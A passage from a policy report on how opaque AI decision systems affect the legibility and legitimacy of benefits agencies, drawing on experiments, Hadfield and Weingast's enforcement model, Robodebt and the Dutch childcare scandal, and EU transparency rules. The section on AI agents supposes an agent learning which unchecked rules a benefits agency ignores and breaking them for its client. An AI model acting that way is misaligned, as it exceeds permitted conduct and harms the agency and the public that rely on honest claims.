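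"Failure by success" is a prediction about what happens over years, while the experiment compared different texts in a survey that typically took six and a half minutes. The experiment supports the third step, since people who learned of serious faults reported less trust, but it does not show that efficient systems lead governments into those faults or that the public would find out about them.

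### Accepting a decision one opposed

The real test of whether a procedure makes decisions acceptable is whether people who lose a vote or a case accept the result. Political scientists call this "losers' consent". Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They asked 181 American workers to vote on three employment proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

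The experiment had four groups. Some participants first spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some saw a visualisation that placed other participants on a scale from opposition to support, and could open those people's profiles and hear them describe their experiences. One group did only the interview, one saw only the visualisation, one did both, and one did neither.

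Among people who had not been interviewed, the visualisation raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above roughly three-quarters of it. Understanding of how the decision was made rose by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, with a 90% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Most researchers use 95% intervals, which are wider, and by that standard the effect would not be distinguishable from zero. The visualisation also had no meaningful effect on which policies people supported. People trusted the decision more while still disagreeing with it, as losers' consent requires.

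The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it also seems to have cancelled most of the visualisation's effect on trust. Among people who were interviewed, the visualisation's estimated gain in trust was only 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The finding is tentative because each group had fewer than 50 people, but an agency that plans to consult claimants at length before overruling them should probably take it seriously.

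The researchers fixed the results of the vote in advance so that every participant lost, and selected the profiles each person saw so that the crowd appeared to support the decision. One participant who suspected that the percentages were not real became convinced that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The profiles were genuine, though not a representative selection. The experiment required this deception, but it also means that the visualisation raised trust in a rigged decision procedure.

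### Why findings on human involvement differ

Earlier studies gave a different impression of what people want. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Different versions of the story varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system, and whether Kim could contest the decision. Being able to contest the decision had a strong effect on how fair people thought the procedure was, accounting for 14% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one.

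It also made no detectable difference whether the same system reconsidered Kim's case with new information or a different human made a fresh decision. Lyons and colleagues (2022) had compared different forms of review and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of review than about who conducted it.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers later found a large effect of human involvement. The study described a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version the AI's output led directly to a warning letter, and in the other a civil servant assessed the output and decided whether to send one. The 223 participants thought the version with the civil servant was more able, more benevolent and more honest, and rated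 its fairness about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- **The human's role.** The bank's employee checked only cases in which the system had low confidence, so perhaps nobody looked at Kim's application. The civil servant made the decision, as did the human in the hiring experiment.
- **Side-by-side comparison.** Wang's respondents saw systems next to each other, which makes a missing human conspicuous. People who read about Kim saw only one system.
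- **Whose case it is.** Job seekers chose a system for themselves, while the people reading about Kim judged a stranger's case.
- **The questions.** Participants in the holiday-rental study rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they rated fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the civil servant.

The holiday-rental study makes two of these explanations less convincing, because its participants also saw only one version and judged someone else's case, yet the effect was large. The human's role seems to be the best explanation, and the researchers emphasise it too, along with their different method of measurement. However, the studies also differ in setting, since one concerned a private bank and the other a public authority, and none of them directly compared a human who supervises with one who decides.

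Wang's results complicate this explanation. When the AI screens applicants first, the human never sees those it rejects, and so cannot help a qualified applicant it rejected by mistake. Respondents still valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human decides after AI suggestions (25.7 points versus 28.7), and the gap did not widen as errors became more common. They may have responded to the words "human decides" without considering what the human could do. If so, an employer could gain most of the approval by placing a person where she can correct very few of the AI's mistakes. These surveys do not measure whether reviewers catch errors in the cases they do see.

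### From answers to acceptance, and from acceptance to legitimacy

All five experiments recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Wuttke's sample resembled the British population in age, sex and political affiliation, but it may not have resembled benefit claimants. People who struggle with online forms are unlikely to sign up, and they may depend most on a telephone line or a face-to-face appeal.

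Studies of hypothetical systems also use hypothetical appeals. In the hiring experiment, an appeal was either available or not, and it placed no burden on the applicant. Interviews give a better idea of what people need from a real appeal. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports how 21 people with experience of renting out their homes would contest a decision by the holiday-rental system. They wanted help understanding the decision, support from the authority and from others in their position, and clarity about who was responsible. An appeal alone was not enough to satisfy people in the loan study either. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 when the decision could not be contested, and still at −0.81 or −0.65 when it could.

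People's opinions of a system are also hard to separate from their opinions of the policy it applies. In the holiday-rental experiment, participants who agreed more with the city's rental policy also thought the decision-maker had more integrity, although the effect was weak. If an agency finds that its system is unpopular, people may therefore be objecting to the benefit rule it applies, and a better explanation or appeal process would do little to change that.

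Behavior is an unreliable measure of recognition. Wang's respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, whether employers that use AI in hiring have the right to decide this way (average 2.85) and whether they would apply to such employers (average 3.24). Some respondents (7.8%) doubted the right but intended to apply anyway. People who need a benefit to pay the rent have even less choice than job applicants, so the 100,000 claims the invented agency receives each year (an illustrative figure) are no evidence that claimants accept how it decides them.

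Even sincere recognition does not establish legitimacy. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), whose Chinese research Abiri relies on, found that legal form made people more accepting of online censorship. Fulay's participants came to trust a result that was fixed in advance. An agency can reasonably use experiments to choose between designs that already meet its obligations, such as two appeal procedures that correct mistakes equally well. If it used experiments to decide whether to offer an appeal at all, claimants' rights would depend on how well the agency had described the alternative.

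## Judging whether opacity could destabilise the institution

An institution is in more danger when people stop acting on its decisions than when they dislike it. The invented benefits agency relies on employers to report wages correctly, on caseworkers to apply its rules, and on tribunals to back it when it is right. Surveys of trust are poor evidence of what these people would do if they could no longer understand the agency's decisions. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) offer a relevant theory in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, where they argue that rules hold only while many people interpret them in the same way.

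### Why enforcement needs a shared reading

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, ask how rules can hold where no government enforces them. Their model has one seller and two buyers who trade repeatedly.

1. In each period, the seller may get a chance to cut costs in a way that harms one of the buyers.
2. If one buyer stops buying for a period, the seller loses too little to be deterred. If both stop, cheating no longer pays.
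3. The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither can observe the other's standards.
4. An outside body publishes rulings on which conduct is wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast call it a "classification institution". It might be a court, or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, and it needs no power to punish anyone.
5. Each buyer joins a boycott, even over a wrong done to the other, if the rulings protect her own interests often enough to repay the cost.

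The boycott stands for any penalty that ordinary people can impose, such as refusing to cooperate or damaging someone's reputation.

The fifth step can be written as an inequality. Let V be what the good is worth to a buyer and P its price. Let θ be the chance in each period that an undeterred seller wrongs her by her own standards, and r the share of those wrongs that the institution also classifies as wrongful. The weight she gives to the next period relative to this one is δ, which is less than 1. If she expects a boycott to work, she joins when

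V(1 − θ) − P ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × rθV

The left side is the profit she gives up by not buying for one period, and the right side is the value to her of preventing future wrongs through a boycott. Suppose V is 100, P is 60, θ is 0.2 and δ is 0.8. She gives up 20 and gains 80r, so she joins if the institution condemns at least a quarter of what she would condemn herself. People can therefore support a rule they often disagree with. But if she thinks the other buyer has only an even chance of joining, her expected gain falls to 40r, and she joins only if the institution condemns at least half of what she would.

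Hadfield and Weingast then ask what a buyer must know before she risks a boycott. They answer with a list of "legal attributes" that resembles philosophers' lists of what makes a system of rules law. The table groups these attributes and adds what seems likely to happen to each when a system that nobody can read does the classifying.

| Attribute of the rulings | Why enforcers need it | What an unreadable system does to it |
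|---|---|---|
| Public and general | To predict how new cases will turn out | People see results but cannot apply them to their own case |
| Clear, with one body that settles doubts | To reach the same answer as everyone else | Two careful readers infer different rules from the same decisions |
| Stable, and applied as announced | To be sure that today's effort pays off later | Retraining can change the rule without anyone outside noticing |
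| Neutral and impersonal | To avoid guessing at hidden interests | Nobody can rule out that the operator's interests shaped the score |
| Open to evidence and argument | To bring in circumstances that nobody foresaw | People do not know which evidence would matter |

Hadfield and Weingast write that an institution can sustain this kind of order only if it has such attributes. The formal proof behind the theory shows only that order can last when rulings are clear and unique. The idea that order breaks down without such rulings is a plausible conjecture.

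### How quickly coordination fails

An example invented for this report shows how much may depend on a rule's clarity. Ten people want to boycott a business that breaks a rule, and the boycott works if at least six join. Each person reads the rule independently, then joins if they have read it correctly and stays away otherwise.

| Chance that each person reads the rule correctly | Chance that the boycott works |
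|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 96.7% |
| 0.7 | 85.0% |
| 0.6 | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% |

When one person in ten misreads the rule, the boycott almost never fails, but when four in ten do, it fails more than a third of the time.

The true position is probably worse, because people also consider what others will do. Suppose each person joins only if she sees at least an 80% chance of success. If each of the others reads the rule correctly with probability 0.6, the chance of success is about 73% even if she joins, so she does not. If everyone reasons this way, nobody joins, and the chance of success falls from 63% to zero. Hadfield and Weingast make the same point in general terms. A buyer must be able to predict a ruling, expect the others to predict it, and expect them to expect the same of her. They conclude that a legal order can tolerate much less uncertainty than any one of its members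 could.

However, the example assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all ten take their interpretation from the same newspaper, they will act together whether or not the newspaper is right. An opaque agency might therefore remain stable for a long time if most people believe the same simplified account of what its model does.

An unreadable system could also publish a final verdict on every case. In the formal model, this is enough to coordinate a boycott over past conduct. One traditional objection to relying on verdicts alone is that no human authority could answer everyone's questions, but an AI system could answer millions cheaply. People would still have to disclose their circumstances to ask, and the next retraining might change the answer, so they might be unable to plan even if the system could coordinate punishment for past conduct.

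Hadfield and Weingast note that the seller could equally be a ruler whom citizens want to restrain. In that version, the invented agency is now the party to be deterred, and the shared rules are the laws that bind it. If its system wrongly stops 3,500 payments a year (an illustrative figure) and each claimant sees only her own letter, claimants may not realise that they have a reason to act together. Opacity would then weaken the legal order around the agency by helping a bad scheme to last.

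### Small rules as a test of whether order holds

People need to know what the rules are and whether others still enforce them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that apparently pointless rules help with the second. They call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. One man uses bright feathers, and the others mock him. The rules do not seem to improve the hunting, since the men used only nine of the 402 arrows they carried on nine foraging trips. But each arrow gives the group a chance to see who still objects when somebody breaks a rule.

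The researchers tested the idea with simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one agent is a potential victim and another is a bystander, who either always punishes violations or never does. If the interaction involves an important rule, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. The victim neither gains nor loses in interactions over a silly rule, but both agents learn whether the other is a punisher. Signalling that they are punishers slightly reduces punishers' payoff each time. Membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers, and agents can leave at any point. Silly interactions are added to the important ones, so when 90% of interactions are silly, an agent makes ten observations for every important interaction.

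The agents begin by believing that the share of punishers is 60%. In one set of runs, they believe this as firmly as if they had already watched 50 people, and in another, as if they had watched only two. Seeing a single non-punisher lowers the confident agent's estimate to about 59% and the unsure agent's to 40%, which is below the level at which membership is worthwhile. Unsure agents may therefore abandon a sound group after one bad experience.

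| Situation | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|
| 60% are punishers, and agents are confident of it | Groups shrink and collapse more often, because the signals cost something and reveal little |
| 60% are punishers, but agents are unsure | If signals are cheap, more groups survive |
| Only 40% are punishers, and agents are unsure | If signals are cheap, groups collapse faster, which benefits members who would do better to leave |

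In the second situation, when 90% of interactions were silly, about three-quarters of groups lasted for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either died out or lost most of their members before stabilising.

The simulated agents knew every rule and were uncertain only about enforcement, so the results concern a different gap in legibility from the one an unexplained score creates. They also depend on the assumption that someone who enforces a trivial rule will enforce a serious one, which seems true of some people and not of others. Still, they suggest a drawback of automation that an agency could easily miss. If a machine handles every late form and minor query out of sight, claimants and staff have fewer occasions to see that somebody is applying the rules consistently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a similar question about self-driving cars,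 which might leave human drivers with less evidence about one another if the cars ignored the small customs of the road.

### When AI agents have to read the institution

Increasingly, the party dealing with an agency may be an AI agent, a system that carries out someone's general instruction over many steps. Suppose a claimant asks one to obtain every benefit she is entitled to. The form has a question about whether a partner lives with her, and her boyfriend stays three nights a week. Her instruction does not settle how the agent should answer. A more detailed instruction could cover this question, but others would still come up, because nobody can foresee every choice an agent will have to make.

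People fill such gaps by drawing on laws and customs, but these are incomplete too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even deciding whether a driver broke a speed limit can depend on visibility and whether children were nearby. The rule people enforce may also differ from the one on paper. The researchers therefore think that developers cannot simply build the rules in, and that agents will often have to learn them.

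Hadfield and others use "normative competence" to mean the ability to work out from experience which norms a community enforces, and to adjust to them. This ability does not guarantee good behaviour, because a competent agent could also discover which rules a benefits agency never checks and break them on its client's behalf. A trustworthy agent would also follow the rules when nobody was likely to notice a breach.

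In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in language models. They put a small model, the newcomer, in a group with two other models that were discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as including a star emoji or replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others replied only "No response." If it followed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which made its answers more accurate. The 48 rules were arbitrary so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training.

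Giving the newcomer a record of the last ten discussions was not enough, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, was used as the newcomer. The researchers then added a separate component that edited the newcomer's drafts to fit the group's rule, and tried four designs. The most successful made the drafts resemble the other members' messages, and the edited drafts followed the rule 61% of the time on average. A design that wrote down the supposed rule before applying it reached 63% with the largest of the three models tested in that role, but only 12% and 6% with the other two. Success could also depend on details as trivial as which invented word the rule required. With one combination of design and model, newcomers learned to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" less than 2%.

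The researchers also gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce. Newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best generally copied the most. The models mostly kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage, such as when the habit was opening with a sonnet despite a 200-word limit. The strongest model's accuracy and its success in following the rule both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but in studies that Wynn and colleagues cite, they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

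Most of these models were small, and the strongest systems available in late 2026 might do considerably better. The task was also hard partly because the models were told nothing after a mistake. As the researchers note, stating the rule would have reduced the task to following an instruction. A benefits agency can state its rules, but if it gives only results, agents and human advisers will both have to imitate successful claims, including features that were irrelevant to their success.

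An agency might publish its rules and rulings in a form that software can query, with a human panel to settle doubtful cases. The institution would then have to be legible to software as well as to people. People would still need to be able to read the rules themselves, because a claimant who could learn a rule only by asking her AI agent would depend on that agent to understand the law.

### Robodebt: a simple calculation and a hidden legal problem

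Australia's Robodebt scheme is a test of whether opacity is what damages an institution. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid since 2010–11. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while claiming. In The Conversation, an expert who wrote a report for the public inquiry explained that averaging misjudged students and others without steady full-time work, and conflicted with social security policy going back to the 1980s.

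The New Daily (2023) reported that the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

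Many people could understand Robodebt's averaging, but that did not enable them to stop it. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry's report, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts solely by averaging until November 2019.

Doubts about whether the rule was lawful were much harder to see. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about this. *Accountability and justice*, the final report of a separate inquiry by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, has a section on "the deliberate withholding of information". This opacity came from secrecy, so a clearer algorithm would not have fixed it.

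Some claimants appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous decisions by the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal that struck down averaging. But the tribunal did not generally publish its first-tier decisions. One claimant could have her debt cancelled while the next had to argue the case from the beginning, unaware that anyone had won. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the tribunal classified the conduct as wrongful, but its rulings lacked the publicity that would have let others act on them.

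The scheme stopped relying on averaging as a case reached the Federal Court, which could give a single public answer. This fits the theory, but the government also had to obey the court, so we cannot use the episode to separate the effect of people sharing one interpretation from the effect of a binding judgment. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government acknowledged the finding that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

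### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2012, it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal*. It could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small shortfall. The parliamentary committee that investigated found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

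Opacity played a larger part in the Dutch childcare benefits case than in Robodebt. The authority used a risk model in which not having Dutch nationality could raise a parent's score, and parents could not find out why it had selected them. But the most damaging decision was to demand large repayments for small errors, and parents understood that demand. They could take their case to a judge, but for years the administrative courts accepted the authority's strict interpretation of the law.

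The scandal also limits what one can infer from the simulations of silly rules. Those rules helped only when following and enforcing them was a small burden. If a missing signature or receipt can ruin a family, enforcing the requirement does not reassure anybody that the system works, even if the requirement looks like a minor formality.

### Which of the failures did the damage?

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
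|---|---|---|
| The rule | Averaging created debts without a legal basis | Officials treated small mistakes as fraud |
| Opacity | Simple arithmetic, concealed legal doubts | Parents could not see why the authority had selected them |
| Appeals | Claimants won, but the scheme continued | Courts long upheld the strict interpretation |

The clearest way to separate these causes is to imagine removing one at a time. If the Australian government had published its formula but changed nothing else, it would still have collected unlawful debts. If it had also published the legal advice, opponents could probably have stopped the scheme sooner. If it had treated the early tribunal decisions as binding on all of the scheme, most of the later debts might never have existed. In the Dutch case, explaining the risk score would have exposed the use of nationality, but each parent would still have owed the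 money until the authority or a court changed the rule.

It therefore seems that bad rules caused most of the direct damage, and that the failure of appeals allowed it to continue. Secrecy made both problems harder to correct. The technical opacity of machine learning played no part in Robodebt and probably a secondary part in the Dutch scandal. These are judgements about what might have happened otherwise. Two cases chosen because they went badly also cannot show how often opaque systems cause no trouble.

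A more recent Australian case comes closer to testing the effect of opacity itself. In October 2026, the federal ombudsman criticised an algorithm that determines how much support older people receive at home. *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, a UA.News article relaying The Guardian, reported his finding that there was no meaningful public explanation of how the tool turns assessors' entries into a result. Assessors could not change a result themselves, even when they thought it was clinically wrong. He concluded that a reasonable person could not be confident that the tool was fair and consistent. He also concluded that the department had not carried out the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on transparency. It is too early to know whether assessors or families will stop cooperating with the tool.

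The department is not unusual. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and ten did not mention the subject. Information Age reported that the Robodebt inquiry had already recommended making "business rules and algorithms" available for independent experts to examine.

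### Why opaque bureaucracies last

Opacity does not usually seem to destroy institutions. Human bureaucracies have always been hard to understand, and many have outlived the governments that created them. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, but the tax authority survived. Australia still has an agency that pays benefits, despite the Robodebt scandal.

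Opaque institutions last partly because they have money and force. A claimant who needs her benefit will do what the agency asks even if its decisions make no sense to her. Hadfield and Weingast accept that official enforcement can make an order more stable, but doubt that the rule of law could rest on it alone. A review of their work in Jotwell highlights their distinction between what it takes for people to obey the law and what it takes for them to help enforce it. They claim that helping requires more. Claimants might therefore go on obeying an opaque agency for years after employers and advisers had stopped helping it.

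Bureaucracies are also easier to predict than they look. Manuals, precedents and colleagues can show how an office usually treats a case, even when an outsider cannot see why an official reached her decision. An agency that uses AI could preserve much of this predictability by publishing rules that its system must follow and keeping them stable. Hadfield and Weingast's theory would then give little reason to worry about the inner workings of the model.

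Automation removes a safeguard that bureaucracies often have unintentionally. When hundreds of officials must carry out an unlawful instruction, any of them can object, apply it leniently or tell a journalist, whereas a program applies it to everyone. The safeguard is unreliable, since Dutch officials enforced a cruel rule for years. But an agency that has dismissed its experienced staff may also find it hard to return to human decisions, as in the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues predict.

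In the model, a classification institution needs support only from people whose help is essential to enforcement. If the wealthy can enforce the rules among themselves, the model allows a stable order that ignores the poor. Employers, caseworkers and judges can withhold something the invented agency needs, so it has a practical reason to remain legible to them. A claimant whose payment has stopped can usually withhold very little, so the agency could remain opaque to her indefinitely and still function. Her claim to an explanation therefore has to rest on what the agency owes her.

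## Writing legibility as a requirement that can be tested

If the agency owes a claimant rules she can read, the written duty has to be precise enough for an inspector to show when the agency has broken it. "The system shall be transparent" is too vague, because an agency could satisfy it with a file of model parameters or a one-page leaflet, and no inspector could prove that either was inadequate.

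A testable requirement specifies an audience, the content it must receive, the form of that content, and a pass mark. Existing instruments specify content fairly well but are often vague about the pass mark. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses an older term, "nominal transparency", for disclosure that its audience cannot understand or use. A requirement can rule this out only if its pass mark involves testing the disclosure with readers.

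### Levels and lists

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, the general public, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

- **Level 1:** a manual with general principles and example scenarios.
- **Level 2:** interactive training material.
- **Level 3:** a way to ask the system why it did what it just did.
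- **Level 4:** a way to ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation.
- **Level 5:** continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

A buyer can therefore demand "level 4 for users", and an inspector can check that the function exists. Establishing that the answers help anyone is harder. Claimants also fit the groups poorly, because the caseworker uses the system and the claimant is closer to a bystander.

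ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO, 2025), published in November 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. It also relates this information to the objectives of different stakeholders. The taxonomy is useful for drafting, because two agencies that promise the same item will mean the same thing by it, but it does not set a minimum level of disclosure. The document also costs 181 Swiss francs, so a welfare adviser would have to pay to read the definitions.

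### Article 13 and its new dates

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text. The provider, who develops the system, must make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover at least:

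- the system's intended purpose
- its tested level of accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- its performance for specific groups, "when appropriate"
- the human oversight measures
- any changes the provider has planned in advance
- where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

An inspector can go through this list and mark what is missing. The general duty is harder to check, because the article doesn't say how well a caseworker must interpret a score or how to test this. Article 13 is also written for the agency, so a claimant benefits only indirectly, if the agency understands its own system better.

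These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late.

| System | Date by which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as benefits or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
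| Already in use before those dates | When its design changes significantly |
| Already in use before those dates and intended for public authorities | When its design changes significantly, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The invented agency could therefore wait until August 2030 if it leaves its present system unchanged. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the transparency rules that did start in August 2026 are those of Article 50, which mainly concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or synthetic content.

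The Omnibus also shortened some entries in the EU's public database. A provider that claims its system poses no significant risk, despite being on the high-risk list, must still register the system. The provider no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds, but it must document its assessment, which national authorities can request. The public will be able to see that a provider has claimed an exemption, but not its reasons.

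European standards may eventually provide the missing pass marks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the Act. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval of the first standard, which covers managing AI systems throughout their life cycle. The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Because it has to suit both benefits agencies and makers of medical devices, it seems unlikely to set the share of claimants who must understand a letter.

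To save time, the standards bodies decided that some drafts could skip the final vote after a positive consultation. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say they will address the comments in the next version. So even if a charity correctly points out that a draft ignores claimants, the bodies might still publish the first version unchanged.

### What a register entry leaves out

Public algorithm registers are meant for the readers Article 13 omits. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have national registers, but their coverage has been poor. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found about 5% of them in the Dutch register. The British register held 33 entries in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Both registers have since grown, but their coverage may not have improved. The Dutch auditors could give a percentage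 only because they had first asked government bodies which systems they used. A registration requirement therefore needs an inventory to check the register against.

Readers may learn little even from a complete register. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) examines a single entry from the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The entry concerns Avola, software that encodes welfare eligibility law as explicit rules and gives caseworkers a recommendation. Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them marked what was missing from a map of the system based largely on the entry. Using a method from industrial safety, the researchers then started from a loss to be prevented and looked for ways the controls against it could fail.

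| Safeguard | What readers could learn about it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | A human makes the final decision | The data are out of date, the caseworker trusts the software, and an eligible person gets nothing |
| Complaint | A complaints procedure exists | Staff treat each complaint separately, so nobody notices a repeated error |
| Ombudsman | The city runs "legal tests" before deployment | No document describes the tests, so the ombudsman cannot assess them |
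| Court | "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes" | Challengers have no findings or error rates to use as evidence |

The abbreviations in the last row stand for assessments of the system's impact on fundamental rights and on data protection. The entry showed that the city had done both but gave no results. Participants could not tell who had carried them out, when, or whether they covered the version of Avola in use. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of violations, but when asked on the form for error metrics, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

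The researchers reasoned out these possible failures rather than observing them, and no claimants took part. Avola also uses explicit rules, so the complexity of machine learning did not cause the gaps. The city could have filled most of them by publishing documents it already had and counting its errors. De Troya and colleagues accept that public bodies are short of staff for this work. They also cite research suggesting that registers make organisations review their own systems, which is a benefit even if no citizen reads the entry.

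### From a norm to a rule that software can check

Some parts of a requirement are precise enough to check by logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for determining, validating, implementing and verifying such requirements. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home.

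1. **Determine.** Developers list what the robot can detect and do. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others then turn principles into rules with a fixed form: when an event happens, respond within a set time, unless some condition holds. Respect for autonomy, for example, becomes a rule about whether a person who has fallen agrees to a call for help.
2. **Validate.** Software searches the rules for contradictions and gaps. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids a call for four minutes if someone who has fallen refuses help. If the alarm sounds a minute after the refusal, the robot cannot obey both. The software also finds that an unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot would never call for the person who most needs it.
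3. **Implement.** Developers build the corrected rules into the training data and into guardrails that constrain the robot while it runs.
4. **Verify.** A program checks a formal model of the design against the rules. In one design, the robot was slow to abandon fetching ingredients, and the program produced the exact sequence of events in which help came after the four-minute limit.

Calinescu and colleagues treat cancelling a system as a legitimate result. If the stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, or the system cannot meet them, nobody should deploy it.

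The invented agency could write some of its duties in the same form:

- When a payment stops, send the claimant a letter within 2 days.
- When a fraud inquiry opens, do not write to the claimant for 28 days.

Each rule looks sensible alone, but they conflict whenever the agency stops a payment because of an inquiry. Software can find that conflict before a claimant does, but someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether to send the letter anyway or keep paying until the 28 days are over. The method also suits deadlines much better than comprehension. A program can verify that the letter goes out on time, but people have to read it to find out whether it is clear.

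### A specimen requirement

The invented agency might adopt the following requirement. All its figures are illustrative.

| Document | Audience | Content and form | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | Claimants without training or an adviser | Every rule that can stop a payment, the records it uses and the evidence that restores payment, in at most ten pages of plain language, online and on paper | After reading, claimants predict at least 80% of outcomes correctly, a gain of at least 15 percentage points |
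| Change log | Advisers and auditors | The old rule, the new rule, who approved it and how many claims it affects, published 14 days before it takes effect | Every change recorded in the system's own logs has a matching entry |
| Register entry | Advisers, journalists and the ombudsman | Purpose, supplier, current version, error rates, the route of challenge, and full impact assessments that name the version they examined | Nine out of ten advisers new to the system find ten specified facts within 20 minutes |

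A change log like this might have alerted HMRC sooner to the unplanned change in its travel matching.

The rulebook is the hardest to write, because the agency's system flags claims by a learned score. "We stop your payment if your score is above the threshold" is accurate but doesn't help readers predict decisions. The agency could allow the model to stop a payment only for reasons listed in the rulebook, or it could describe the model's main patterns and hope that readers can predict enough from them. If no ten-page rulebook passes, the problem may be the system rather than the writing, and the agency would then have to simplify the system.

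### Testing the rulebook by prediction

Abiri's familiarity principle asks whether people can foresee outcomes well enough to act, and a prediction test turns that into a number.

1. The agency fixes the text of the rulebook and the version of the system.
2. Someone outside the agency draws 100 past claims that the rulebook's writers have not seen, 50 that the system flagged and 50 that it did not, and removes the names.
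3. Each of 50 readers receives ten of these claims, five of each kind, and predicts whether payment stops. Nobody tells them the proportions or the answers.
4. They read the rulebook and predict the same ten outcomes again.
5. The score is the gain, the percentage correct after reading minus the percentage correct before.

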